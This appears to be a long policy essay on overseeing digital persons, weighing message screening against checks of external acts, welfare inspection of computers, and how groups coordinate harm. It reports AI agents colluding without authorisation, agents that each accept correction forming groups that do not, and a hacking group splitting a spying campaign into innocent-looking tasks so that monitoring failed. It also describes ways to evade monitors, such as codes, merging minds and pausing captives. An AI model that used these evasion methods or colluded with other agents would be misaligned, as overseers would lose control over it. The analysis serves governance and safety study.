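# Monitoring messages between digital persons, or only their acts in the outside world

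## Digital persons and the two monitoring designs

A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and that society treats as having moral and legal standing. It may be an AI or an uploaded human, whose brain has been scanned and rebuilt in software. No law recognises digital persons today. If they ever live alongside humans, an overseer, staffed by humans or AIs, will need the right to monitor them and to stop dangerous acts, much as police and regulators do now. The overseer could read the messages that digital persons send each other, or it could check only what they do to the world outside their computers.

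Nobody knows how to make an uploaded human. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes an outline of the procedure from Anders Sandberg, which is to scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on hardware that preserves the causal structure of the original. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also considers replacing a living brain part by part. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the main obstacle is that neuroscientists cannot yet observe what a brain does in enough detail to copy it. One critic whom Chomanski discusses also suspects that consciousness might depend on the particular chemistry of neurons, in which case a model would have to reproduce the brain on a far finer scale than advocates of uploading suppose. But when Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts, many of whom already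 worked on the subject, how likely it is that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, the median answer was 90%.

Digital persons might need monitoring even if they are not conscious. Cold Takes points out that unconscious duplicates of humans would still be enormously productive and would still believe themselves conscious, so they could presumably still conspire. But if reading their messages wronged nobody, there would be little reason not to do it beyond the computing required. The choice between the two designs is hard only for minds that have a claim to be left alone, which is why standing belongs in the definition.

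### Four differences from human life

Digital persons would differ from humans in many ways, and four of them bear on monitoring.

Software can be copied exactly and quickly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that population changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime, limited by hardware. A human who wants a thousand accomplices has to recruit them, and any recruit may talk. A digital person with enough money for servers could use a thousand copies of herself instead, at least until their different experiences made them diverge. The overseer can also copy a trusted inspector as often as it likes.

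Digital persons could also think much faster than humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers' clock rates are millions of times higher than neurons' firing rates, and conclude that humanlike digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a digital person would experience about six weeks in one hour. If a human official took an eight-hour working day to make a decision, the digital person would experience a wait of eleven months. No human could read such a person's correspondence as it came in, so software or other digital minds would have to screen it. But running a mind faster costs more money. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human speed. Many digital persons might therefore run at human speed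 or slower.

Monitoring all messages between digital persons also exposes their whole social life. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book on emulated people, reports that he expects them mostly to live and work in virtual reality. When two of them walk through a virtual park, every word and every raised eyebrow is data that passes from one program to another. An overseer who taps a human's telephone hears the calls but misses what people tell each other in person, whereas an overseer who reads all of digital persons' messages sees those conversations too.

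The last difference is that somebody else controls the hardware. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or alter an uploaded mind, or copy it without leaving a trace. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay that accompanies the Cold Takes FAQ, attributes "almost unlimited control" to whoever runs a digital person's surroundings. Chomanski treats this as vulnerability, meaning that one party needs something in order to flourish and can get it only from another, who is free to withhold it. This vulnerability comes in degrees, since a digital person who can move between many independent hosts is less exposed than one who has a single host.

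Humans have privacy by default because watching them takes effort, but a host who runs a digital mind can read it unless something prevents him. An early Gizmodo report on Sandberg's ideas listed loss of privacy among the dangers to emulated people. A digital society would therefore have to use law or engineering to create a private sphere, meaning the thoughts, messages and activities that the overseer cannot observe. Engineering could favour the digital person. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. The host and the overseer may also be different bodies. If a company owns the servers while a public authority does the monitoring, the private sphere needs protection against both.

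### What an overseer could watch

An overseer could watch thoughts, messages or external acts.

Thoughts are the computations inside a single mind, and neither monitoring design covers them. Bostrom and Shulman take seriously the idea that regulators may have to inspect thoughts too, because a sufficiently capable AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". Anyone who accepts this argument will want more monitoring than either design provides.

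A message is anything that one digital person passes to another, whether it is text, a file, or speech and gesture in a virtual room. Messages between copies of the same person count too, because in the Cold Takes picture copies have rights of their own and owe nothing to their creators, and because an overseer worried about conspiracies would want to see what copies say to each other. Bostrom and Shulman, however, suggest that closely related AI instances might share rights and responsibilities, which gives some support to treating two copies as a single mind talking to itself.

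An external act has effects outside the computers on which digital persons live. It works through machines, payments, fabrication or outside networks. Driving a robot, paying a supplier and ordering a part from a workshop are all external acts. So is emailing a biological human, because the email leaves through an outside network. Any external act can be made to pass through an external checkpoint, where the overseer can inspect, delay or refuse it.

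### The two designs

Message screening means that the overseer reads the content of messages between digital persons, or has software classify it, and acts on what it finds. A society that did this would still want to guard its laboratories and payment systems, so it would keep external checkpoints as well. Under external-only monitoring, the overseer watches only those checkpoints. A society therefore has to decide whether to add message screening to checks it would want anyway.

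Cold Takes sketches a settlement that can illustrate the difference between the two designs. Tens of thousands of uploaded people live on a privately owned server, in a simple virtual town of offices, apartments and parks. They have full legal rights, bank accounts and long prepaid contracts with the server's owner, and they work for companies outside. Suppose one of them, Ines, is an engineer. In the morning she quarrels with her husband about whether they can afford a child. She then works on a cooling system with two colleagues, one of them a copy she made of herself last year. Over lunch her friends grumble about the server company's new prices, and somebody jokes about cutting the company's power. In the afternoon she writes to her biological sister, then orders and pays for a test pump from a workshop in the physical world.

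Under message screening, a classifier scans the quarrel, the design talk and the lunch conversation, and flags the joke. A reviewer opens the transcript, reads the morning's earlier messages for context, finds nothing wrong and closes the file. Ines may never learn of the review, though after a few such days she and her friends might well stop joking. The pump order then passes its checkpoint like any other.

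Under external-only monitoring, the overseer doesn't know about the quarrel or the joke. It sees only a letter to a human, a payment and an order. The checkpoint at the workshop compares the pump with a list of controlled parts and holds the order for an hour. If Ines runs at human speed, she hardly notices the delay, but if she runs a thousand times faster, for her the wait lasts six weeks. The design doesn't specify how closely the overseer may read the letter to her sister, so a society that chose it would still have to decide this. If the joke had been serious, the overseer would have had no chance to find out until somebody reached for the power supply.

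That missed chance is the argument for screening. People who plan to act together must agree on an aim, divide the work and set a time, normally by exchanging messages. These messages come before the act, so an overseer who reads them gains lead time, the interval between the first visible sign of a plan and the harm. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to improve coordination technology generally, which they say could make criminal conspiracies easier, from price-fixing to terrorism. They also think that misaligned or criminal AIs may need close surveillance during some phases of the transition to advanced AI. The argument for screening assumes that the planners discuss their plan in messages the overseer can read and understand. It is weaker if they use codes or are similar enough to coordinate without communicating.

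The argument for external-only monitoring is that a digital person who wants to poison a reservoir or build a weapon needs a machine, money, a laboratory or a network connection, and an overseer can check her use of each. If the overseer does this well, most attempts at large-scale physical harm must pass its checks, and digital persons can talk, quarrel and organise freely among themselves. For this to work, the checks must cover every route to the outside world, and a dangerous act must be recognisable when it reaches them, early enough to be stopped. The design also does nothing to protect a digital person whom another torments inside the server. Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern whatever happens on hardware that can house such minds, so they would not accept the design as it stands.

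### Where the question comes from

Writers on emulated minds were discussing monitoring by 2010. In January of that year, Carl Shulman gave a seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, on how competition might favour tightly bound groups of copied minds. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described how a government could use such copies. A state could staff its police with copies of one trusted mind, replacing each after a short period of duty with a fresh copy from the same saved state to keep their loyalties from drifting. It could have one such monitor for every other resident. Shulman recognised that this arrangement could enforce a liberal democratic constitution but could also create a permanent totalitarianism. He separately suggested that states which distrust each other could enforce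 a treaty through joint monitoring teams of such copies. The teams' messages would be public, and kept short to prevent codes. The monitors would regularly be reset to a saved state, erasing what they had learned, so a state that kept the treaty could admit them without fearing that the others would use the information to attack it. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed a similar inspector, a digital mind with full access that reports whether a crime is under way and then discards its memories.

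*Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of that year, describes how digital minds have since moved from a niche topic to one that a growing number of researchers, AI developers and funders take seriously. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* divides the field by aim, into preventing digital minds, protecting them and integrating them into society. The choice between monitoring designs arises only once digital persons exist, and it puts the last two aims in conflict, because reading all their messages may protect digital persons from abuse and still be a poor way of living with them. *Digital minds governance*, which reports interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, found no settled research agenda. Almost all of the interviewees opposed legislating yet, partly because they feared fixing rules that would be hard to reverse. That worry applies to monitoring too, since an overseer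 who already reads all messages is well placed to resist anyone who organises to stop the monitoring.

### Evidence by analogy

There are no digital persons to study, so any evidence has to come from elsewhere. Chomanski describes a common method in applied ethics, which is to find a case on which nearly everyone's judgement is clear and draw a parallel to the disputed one. This works only if the cases match in the respects that matter, and Shulman and Bostrom caution that many human moral practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. An uploaded human who thinks and feels as she did before has about as good a claim to a right to private conversation as she ever had. Bostrom and Shulman support that claim with the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.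 But they argue that freedom of speech and of thought would need adapting for an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, somewhat as campaign finance law limits what billionaires may do with their money.

Human institutions have long opened letters, tapped telephones and inspected payments and cargoes. Their record is evidence of how officials use a power to read messages, and of how people write when they suspect someone is reading. Much of this should carry over where the overseers are human, or where the digital persons are recent uploads with human habits. The record is a poor guide to quantities, however. Wages have always limited how many people a human state could watch, and Shulman's monitor for every resident removes that limit. The record probably understates what total screening would take away, because people whose telephones were tapped could still talk privately on a walk,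 and digital persons could not. It probably also overstates how much warning overseers would get, because humans plan more slowly than digital persons could.

Present AI agents are closer to the case in other ways. They are software and exchange messages at software speed, and in the incidents of 2026 groups of them acted together without authorisation. Researchers can read their logs and rerun them, which historians cannot do with a conspiracy. But companies train these agents for set tasks and can switch them off at will, and no court has had to decide whether reading an agent's messages wrongs it. Researchers can therefore use an agent's log to study how a joint plan forms and whether a monitor would have caught it, but not to learn what Ines loses when a reviewer reads the transcript of her lunch.

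## Sorting acts and harms by where they happen

Under either design, somebody has to decide what counts as a thought, a message or an external act. Human-rights law already distinguishes thoughts from messages. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, which governments may not limit even in an emergency. Messages have weaker protection. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with correspondence, so the law can let a judge authorize the police to open a letter, and Article 19 lets states restrict expression by law when, for example, national security requires it.

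Lawyers call the protected inner side the *forum internum*. According to *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum* (2022), a policy brief on digital rights, the external side begins when a person expresses a thought or opinion. Shaheed's *Freedom of thought*, a 2021 report to the United Nations, proposes that the right to freedom of thought has four parts: people need not disclose their thoughts, nobody may punish people for them, nobody may alter them by impermissible means, and states should maintain conditions in which people can think freely. İnanç Özgürlüğü Girişimi's *UN Special Rapporteur freedom of thought increasingly violated worldwide* points out that the report does not settle what a thought is.

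Humans can live with that gap because the police can open their letters but can't read their thoughts. A digital person's thoughts and messages are both data in a computer, and whoever runs the computer can copy either. It then matters a great deal whether the law classes the data as thought or as a message, because a court may weigh the privacy of a letter against a danger but may not weigh the privacy of a thought. Conspirators would gain if the law classed their conversation as thought, and an overseer would gain if it classed the conspirators' memories as messages.

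### Where one mind ends

Suppose Ines, the engineer from the virtual town, leaves a note for her copy. The note is a message if Ines and her copy are two people, but if they are one person, it is closer to a diary entry and counts as thought.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the counting problem through legal liability. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing Anna alone achieves nothing, so the law must treat them as a single agent and punish both. They conclude that the law should draw the boundaries of an AI agent around a coherent set of goals, regardless of which copies or programs share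 it.

That test suits punishment, but it would give odd results for privacy. A thousand copies with one aim would count as one agent, so their notes would have the absolute protection of thought, even though an overseer would most want to read them. Copies who had drifted apart and quarrelled would lose that protection. A society can avoid this by punishing a group of copies as one agent while still classing the notes between them as messages, because each copy may know things the others don't and can refuse what they ask. An overseer who screens messages would then read Ines's note. An overseer who watches only external checkpoints would leave it alone whether the society counted the copies as one agent or many, and would need to decide who counts as the same agent only when somebody had to answer for an external act.

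The count of persons can also be too low. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines which processes in a large language model belong to the same mind, and allows that one model may host several minds, perhaps of different kinds. The proposals it discusses include grouping processes by the coherence of their values, or by whether they show concern for their own welfare. If a program that looks like one person houses two, some of its apparent thoughts are messages between persons, and an overseer could find them only by reading everything the program computes.

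Two digital persons might also share a store of memories, so that Ines's copy remembers in the afternoon what Ines learned in the morning. Philosophers who study overlapping minds distinguish between a link that produces a matching experience in each mind and a single experience that belongs to both. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who are joined at the head, may be an example of one or the other. A bridge of nerve tissue seems to carry sensations between their brains. Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

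If the store gives Ines's copy a duplicate of a memory, the duplicate works like a message, and the law could treat it as one. If both minds use a single memory as they think, that memory is part of each mind's thought. An overseer could hardly tell the two cases apart without looking inside the minds, and conspirators would soon learn to leave information in the store instead of sending it. Message screening therefore either leaves a large gap or extends to memory, where the human right is absolute. The least bad rule is probably to treat an entry as a message once a second person reads it, though monitoring only external acts would avoid the need for such a rule.

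The same philosophical debate is relevant to how many people an intrusion wrongs. If two friends shared the feeling in one hand and somebody hit that hand with a hammer, most people would say two people had suffered, even if there was only one sensation. One explanation is that a pain is bad largely because of how it affects the rest of a person's mental life, and the friends' mental lives are otherwise separate. By similar reasoning, a reviewer who opens a memory shared by two people intrudes on both if they lead different lives, but on something closer to one person if they share nearly everything.

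Merging is harder still to classify. Two digital persons might join into one stream of thought, work out a plan, and separate with the plan in both their memories, without sending any messages while merged. Some philosophers take seriously the idea that a group could have a mind while its members keep theirs, in which case one signal would be both a message between members and a thought of the group. If such signals were protected as thoughts, any close-knit gang could claim that protection by calling itself a mind. A more workable rule would class signals as messages whenever the parties can live and act apart. An overseer who relied on screening messages would still have to record or restrict mergers, because even a short merger would let two persons plan without sending any. At an external checkpoint, mergers would add only the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for what a merged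 person buys.

### Messages that do things

Some messages change the person who receives them. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread among AI agents, includes an exchange between two agents, Fern and Grove, about whether AIs deserve moral consideration. Grove begins with an empty memory. In the same turn as its reply to Fern, it writes to its memory and says that only its files give it continuity between sessions. Fern then offers to send documents that carry the idea further. Accepting a message can change who an agent like Grove is in its next session.

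Fern gives reasons and Grove answers them, so this appears to be persuasion. A file that changed Grove's goals directly would be an assault. Bostrom and Shulman expect digital minds to be open to such direct reprogramming, and note that an attacker could practise on an exact copy until the attack worked on everyone copied from the same mind. The file would be sent as a message, but it would harm the recipient's thought. Shaheed's list includes protection against impermissible alteration of thought, so freedom of thought, usually a reason not to inspect people's minds, here supports checking the messages they receive.

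Message screening could stop a rewriting attack that the classifier recognised, whereas monitoring only outside acts would not reveal the attack until the altered person acted outside. But Ines could screen her own incoming mail, as people now do for computer viruses, so the overseer would not have to run the filter. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that an earlier saved state of a person could review a change after seeing its effects, and approve or veto it. That would help with victims who are delighted with their new goals and would never complain.

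A payment order is also data that one program sends another, but it is an external act because it moves money. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the "A-corp", that shows how a checkpoint could tell such orders from talk. An A-corp is a company that humans own and AIs run, and each of its acts must carry a secure digital certificate. An AI may say what it likes to a supplier without the certificate, but the company has not legally acted until the AI sends an order that carries one. That order binds the company, and its human owners are identifiable.

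Payments between digital persons should pass the same checkpoint, because the recipient can spend the money outside. Even an overseer who never reads a message therefore learns a lot about Ines. Her payments may show that she sees a therapist or gives money to a campaign against the overseer. External-only monitoring protects what people say to each other much better than it protects what they buy.

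The difference between the two designs is less clear for letters to humans. Suppose Ines, a digital person, writes to her human sister and persuades her to order a dangerous chemical. The letter is an external act, but it is also private correspondence, and some of that privacy belongs to the sister, who already has rights. The purchase is the sister's act, and the supplier can check it like any other order. If the checkpoint records only that a letter passed, the overseer may never connect the purchase with Ines. If the checkpoint reads such letters, the overseer is screening everything digital persons write to humans.

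Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people who deal with extremely persuasive AIs might have to use special interfaces or have their own guardian AI. This would protect the human without an overseer reading the messages, which seems better for most correspondence. It also limits special precautions to dangerous cases, since an uploaded engineer who writes no more persuasively than she used to gives little reason for them.

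Dangerous instructions are different, because an overseer can't distinguish instructions for making a pathogen from harmless text without reading them. External-only monitoring must therefore include reading what digital persons send to the outside world before it is published, because nobody can recall instructions once strangers have copied them. This intrudes less than reading private letters, since the author meant strangers to see the text, but it is still censorship, and the society would need narrow rules about what the overseer may block.

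If Ines posts the same recipe on a noticeboard inside the server, it is a message to her neighbours. If the overseer relies only on external checkpoints, thousands of residents could learn the recipe without the overseer knowing, though each would still need a laboratory. Bostrom and Shulman warn that when safety depends on keeping certain knowledge scarce, unrestricted access to AI help with finding things out may be too risky without other security mechanisms. Posts like Ines's are less of a worry when laboratories check their orders well.

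Starting a new mind doesn't fit any of the three classes. Ines could do it with computing power she already rents. Nobody receives a message, nothing leaves the server, and the result is another person rather than a thought. It belongs to a fourth class, internal acts, which also includes copying, pausing, altering and deleting someone. Neither monitoring design covers these acts directly. But Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must regulate the creation of minds, because mass-produced minds could decide elections or exhaust the funds for a universal basic income, and because firms might create minds whose lives go badly.

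An external checkpoint may detect some sign of this. Arbel and colleagues observe that an AI can't run without computing power, so somebody who starts ten thousand minds will probably have to buy or rent a lot of it. But Ines could make room for one more mind without buying any, by running herself at half speed.

### Which monitoring could stop which harm

Most serious harm to digital persons would consist of internal acts. The table sorts harms by where they happen, assuming a competent overseer. It also includes computer inspection (examining what a machine is running), which is not part of either design.

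| Harm | Where it happens | Reading messages | External checkpoints | Inspecting computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a weapon or attacking an outside network | Outside | May reveal the plan | Can stop the act | May reveal preparations |
| Persuading a human to commit a crime | In a letter, then outside | Can stop the letter | Only by reading the letter | Little help |
| Publishing dangerous instructions to the world | At the outside network | May reveal drafts | Only by reading the text | Little help |
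| Threats or fraud between digital persons | In messages | Can stop it | May show money moving | Little help |
| Overwriting someone's goals with a message | In a message, then in thought | Can stop a recognisable attack | No help | Can find an altered mind |
| Stealing a copy of a person | Inside, sometimes across an outside network | May reveal buyers | Can stop a copy that leaves | Can find the copy |
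| Imprisoning, tormenting or deleting a person | Inside | Only if somebody writes about it | No help | Can find a surviving victim |
| Starting minds in order to exploit them | Inside | Only if somebody writes about it | May show large purchases of computing | Can find them |
| Abusing a mind inside one's own mind | In thought | No help | No help | Only by reading thoughts |

When the message itself does the harm, as with threats, fraud and rewriting attacks, message screening has a clear advantage over external checkpoints. Its advantage is small for imprisonment and torment, which call for someone who can look inside the computer.

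### The case for governing hardware

Bostrom and Shulman argue for that kind of access because the victims would be helpless. Somebody could create a digital mind, imprison it, mistreat it, copy it against its will or kill it, all within one computer and with no outward sign. They therefore want society to govern any hardware that can house such minds, even privately owned computers, and they compare the service this would need to child protection agencies.

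They also argue that if most citizens and most of the economy are inside computers, then worker safety, minimum wages and the protection of property are matters inside computers too. A group of copies may earn its living from the skills and knowledge it embodies, so one theft could ruin them all, and pirating the software could amount to kidnapping. War would also change, because an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can keep the machines running and take the output, whereas massacring a human population destroys the country's output.

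The argument is a strong reason to give officials some power to enter, but a weaker reason to monitor everything all the time. Serious crimes happen in private houses, and most societies let officials in when they have grounds, without putting cameras in every home. But child-protection agencies can work this way because teachers, doctors and neighbours see the child and notice when something is wrong. Nobody outside a sealed computer sees the mind running on it, so officials who waited for grounds might never get them. The analogy therefore supports routine visits more than it first appears to.

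"Any hardware" could also cover a great many machines. Bostrom and Shulman hold that significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, which would exempt simple devices such as kitchen timers. But nobody knows where the threshold lies, and better software would reduce the hardware needed to run a given mind.

To detect mind crime, the abuse of conscious beings that an AI creates within its own mind, inspectors would have to examine that mind as well as the AI's messages. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, a contented digital actor may play a character in agony, just as human actors do. But if the actor does this by generating an inner model of the character that really suffers, that model is a victim even though the actor feels fine.

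If that is possible, asking the actor how she feels will not help. Philosophical work on minds made of other minds suggests that a mind might easily be happy while one tiny part of it suffered, though it might find it hard to be happy if both its halves were miserable.

The idea of mind crime, in which the victim exists inside another person's mind, conflicts with the human right to freedom of thought. The usual argument for making that right absolute is that thinking alone hurts nobody else. That argument fails if a thought can contain a victim, and a society that believes this could say that it punishes the injury rather than the thought. Its inspectors would still have to read thoughts to find the injury, and they would need to tell a vividly imagined character from a real sufferer, which nobody has a test for. Bostrom and Shulman say that even pain and pleasure are difficult to distinguish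 in current AI systems.

The conflict may be narrower than it seems. If a conscious being needs a lot of computation, an uploaded human with just enough hardware for one human mind has little room to run another. A society could leave such people's thoughts alone and limit this sort of inspection to minds with far more computing power than they need for themselves. Somebody like Ines would keep an absolute right, while a vast AI would have a qualified one. People could dispute where to draw the line, but it follows from the reason for the exception.

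### A nightwatchman with a short list of prohibitions

In August 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a proposal about space settlement. The paper tests how little an overseer could watch if it cared only about the worst outcomes. Its title comes from Robert Nozick's name for a minimal state, which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends against attack. Under the proposal, every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which would keep enough power over the resulting colony to enforce a short code.

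The proposal puts a nightwatchman in each colony because news of a crime might take millions of years to reach a neighbouring galaxy. Punishment that late deters nobody, so the nightwatchman has to prevent violations.

Its code would forbid colonists from seizing resources that belong to others or wasting resources in a race to claim more. They also could not create suffering on an astronomical scale or do anything that might destroy the rest of the universe, such as triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys all particles inside it. They would govern themselves in other matters. Forethought also considers letting the nightwatchman enforce contracts between star systems when both parties ask, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

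External-only monitoring suits the first two prohibitions, because launching a fast probe or building a universe-destroying weapon takes machinery. The nightwatchman would watch for departing spacecraft, industrial build-up and attempts to disable it. It might have to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system. A footnote to *A nightwatchman on every probe* mentions Nick Bostrom's "freedom tags", which individuals would wear so that the authorities could watch them, and expresses the hope that watching large-scale industrial technology would be enough.

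Causing suffering doesn't require a factory of that kind. A data centre that runs a billion happy minds may look from outside much like one that runs a billion tormented ones. Forethought gives a similar example about trade, in which Earl pays somebody in another galaxy to run copies of him but can't verify that they do, because from space a computer full of Earls looks about the same as one running something else. A nightwatchman that must forbid torture has the same difficulty. It could count the data centres and measure their electricity use without learning which of them to stop.

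This is why even such a short code leads to audits of computing. Forethought says that enforcing the prohibitions "probably requires" that the nightwatchman or a trusted delegate can audit how colonists use computing and other resources. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman enforced only the code. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, since a disaster in one could no longer spread. It concedes that this would not prevent suffering, because the victims are in the galaxy where the harm happens.

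*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a narrower proposal, a superintelligence for Earth that would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and premature claims to space, and leave ordinary murders to national police. Its listed duties do not include a ban on creating suffering, and the paper's author expects minimally intrusive surveillance to be enough. The superintelligence would still have to look inside some computers, because it must either prevent training runs that might produce a rival superintelligence or audit the rival.

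An auditor looking for a rival superintelligence can concentrate on the largest training runs and the systems they produce, but one looking for victims has to know what ordinary computers are doing long after training is over. Forethought's code makes the search for victims easier by forbidding only astronomical suffering, which would presumably take an astronomical amount of computing. But a nightwatchman who ignores small computers would miss a single stolen copy of Ines, so a society that wanted to protect her would need local inspectors as well.

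### Finding captives without reading the mail

External-only monitoring cannot detect internal harm. Message screening could catch some of it. Traffickers in stolen minds would have to contact buyers, and a gang that bullied its neighbours would send them threats.

Monitoring messages helps a captive much less. Suppose a thief copies Ines and runs the copy on a machine with no network connection, so she can't send anything. If the thief works alone, he has no reason to write to anyone either, and even a perfect classifier would have no messages to check. If the machine is connected, the thief controls what it sends, so he can block the captive's messages or send cheerful ones in her name.

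Even honest messages may not reveal mistreatment. Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for AIs as capable as a human adult. An employer could engineer minds to agree to bad treatment, or find one unusually compliant worker and copy him until the copies formed an exploited underclass. These workers might never complain in their messages. Bostrom and Shulman's case for governing hardware therefore gives only limited support to reading messages. It supports welfare inspection, which a society could combine with either design.

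A welfare inspector would visit a computer, find out who lived there, and speak to them without the host listening. The inspector could look for signs that somebody had altered the residents and check their treatment against their contracts. While it lasted, the visit could be more intrusive than any reading of messages, though using a digital inspector who forgot everything except its verdict would reduce the loss of privacy. The inspector would also be examining the host's conduct, whereas message screening treats the residents as suspects.

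Digital persons may run fast, and the faster they run, the more often inspectors would have to visit. At a thousand times human speed, a captive would live through a thousand years between annual inspections. Inspecting once per month of the captive's experience would require a visit about every 43 minutes. In practice, the inspectors would have to be software running on the server, and inspection would begin to resemble permanent surveillance.

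A host could also pause his captives and store them as encrypted files before an inspector arrived. The paused minds would feel nothing, but he could restart them afterwards. To detect this, inspectors could meter the machine between visits and compare the computing it has used with what the known residents would need. A large unexplained remainder would justify a closer look. Metering is an attractive first step because it doesn't require reading anyone's thoughts or letters, although a host might disguise the remainder as weather forecasting or some other heavy calculation.

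Rights to complain and to leave would let residents start the process themselves. Bostrom and Shulman write that present AI training would be extremely unethical if done to humans, partly because it has no provision for release and no competent authority responsible for the subjects' welfare. They note that existing AI systems generally can't argue for their own interests and would depend on human advocates. They recommend that at least the largest AI organisations appoint somebody to represent those interests.

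A right to complain is useless without a channel that the host can neither read nor block. A society could require each host to give every resident a regular private call with an advocate, and treat a missed call as grounds for inspection. Overseers could then treat silence as evidence, which they cannot do if they only read what people send. This would work well for known residents of a lawful server, but it would not help a mind whose existence nobody had recorded. A sophisticated captor might also train a compliant copy to take the calls.

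A right to leave would deal with many ordinary abuses before they became crimes. A host who raised prices or neglected safety would lose customers, and residents with several hosts to choose from would be less vulnerable in Chomanski's sense. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a mind can survive a transfer from one computer to another, and that this need not be objectionable if the person consents. But moving a program normally means copying it to the new computer and deleting the original. If the host keeps the original running, one copy of Ines has left and another is still there. A right to leave therefore has to include a right to have the original deleted, and somebody has to check that the host has done it.

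A digital person who left a computer over an outside network would pass through an external checkpoint, where monitors could ask whether she was leaving willingly. This is one way external-only monitoring could protect people inside computers, because a kidnapper moving a stolen copy over that network would face the same check. He would try to disguise the copy as ordinary data, and if he encrypted it well, the monitors might see only a very large file.

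None of these remedies requires the overseer to read conversations between digital persons, but all of them require officials to know which computers house minds. Lawful hosts can register. To find the others, the overseer would have to look for large purchases of chips and electricity, which are external acts, and send inspectors to buyers who couldn't explain them. Inspectors would probably find a hidden server farm with thousands of captives, but they would be much less likely to find one stolen copy on a second-hand machine.

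## What messages add to a group's power to do harm

Inspecting computers would protect captive digital persons better than reading messages would, so the case for message screening rests mainly on coordination risk, the risk that minds acting together will do harm that none of them would or could do alone. Estimating this risk requires comparing a group whose members exchange messages with the same number of similar minds working separately. Comparing the group with a single mind would exaggerate the effect of messages, because a thousand minds can do more harm than one even if they never communicate.

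### Pooling discoveries and dividing the work

Messages let a group combine what its members find out. Suppose a crime needs three separate discoveries, and each digital person has a 1% chance of making any given one. Someone working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If a thousand people work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about one in a thousand. If they share what they find, each discovery needs only one finder, and the group's chance of getting all three is above 99.9%.

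The calculation assumes that each person's luck is independent of everyone else's, which would be badly wrong for copies. If a thousand copies of Ines, the engineer from the virtual town, all overlook the same thing, sharing notes won't help them. If every copy finds exactly the same things, the chance falls back to one in a million. Copies might trust each other easily, but people with different training would usually have more to tell each other.

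Pooling can also add less than the arithmetic suggests, since writing and reading notes takes effort. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic searched software for security flaws, once with a coordinated swarm of agents and once with independent agents. After adjusting for how much text each group had processed, the two found similar numbers of flaws. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed counts and one agent can use another's finding to decide what to look for. That seems right, because agents can search separate parts of a program without communicating, but an agent has to know about two flaws to combine them into one attack.

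A group can also divide a crime into parts that look harmless. If Ines orders a pump, a friend rents a shed and a third person buys a common solvent, a check of each transaction by itself would give no reason to stop any of them. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that the hacking group GTG-1002 had done something similar with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks and gave the tasks to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed.

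People can carry out such tasks without agreeing to the crime or even knowing about it. Somebody still has to assign the work and combine the results, normally by sending messages, but those messages can look as innocent as the orders. An overseer who read them one at a time could miss the plan, as happened at the checkpoint.

Anderson concludes from cases like this one that safe individuals can form an unsafe group. He cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that agents who each accept correction can form a group that doesn't, and Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that compete for resources or hand work to each other, and in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* they describe failures that no individual agent accounts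 for. An overseer who interviewed every resident of the virtual town and found each one harmless would still not know what they might do together.

### Recruits who wait for each other

Some crimes need several people who knowingly take part. Recruiting them is risky in human conspiracies, because anyone who declines can go to the police. Even willing recruits may not act if acting alone would ruin them. Each needs to know that the others will act, and that they expect her to act too. Something is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

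The political scientist Michael Chwe showed in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000) why who talks to whom can matter more than the number of willing people. In one example, four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part. They are linked in a square, so each talks to two neighbours but not to the person opposite. Ines learns that both her neighbours are willing on these terms, so she knows there are enough rebels. But she doesn't know whether the person opposite is willing. If not, each of her neighbours knows of only one other willing person, Ines, and will stay at home. She can't rely on them, so she stays at home too. The other three reason in the same way, and there is no revolt.

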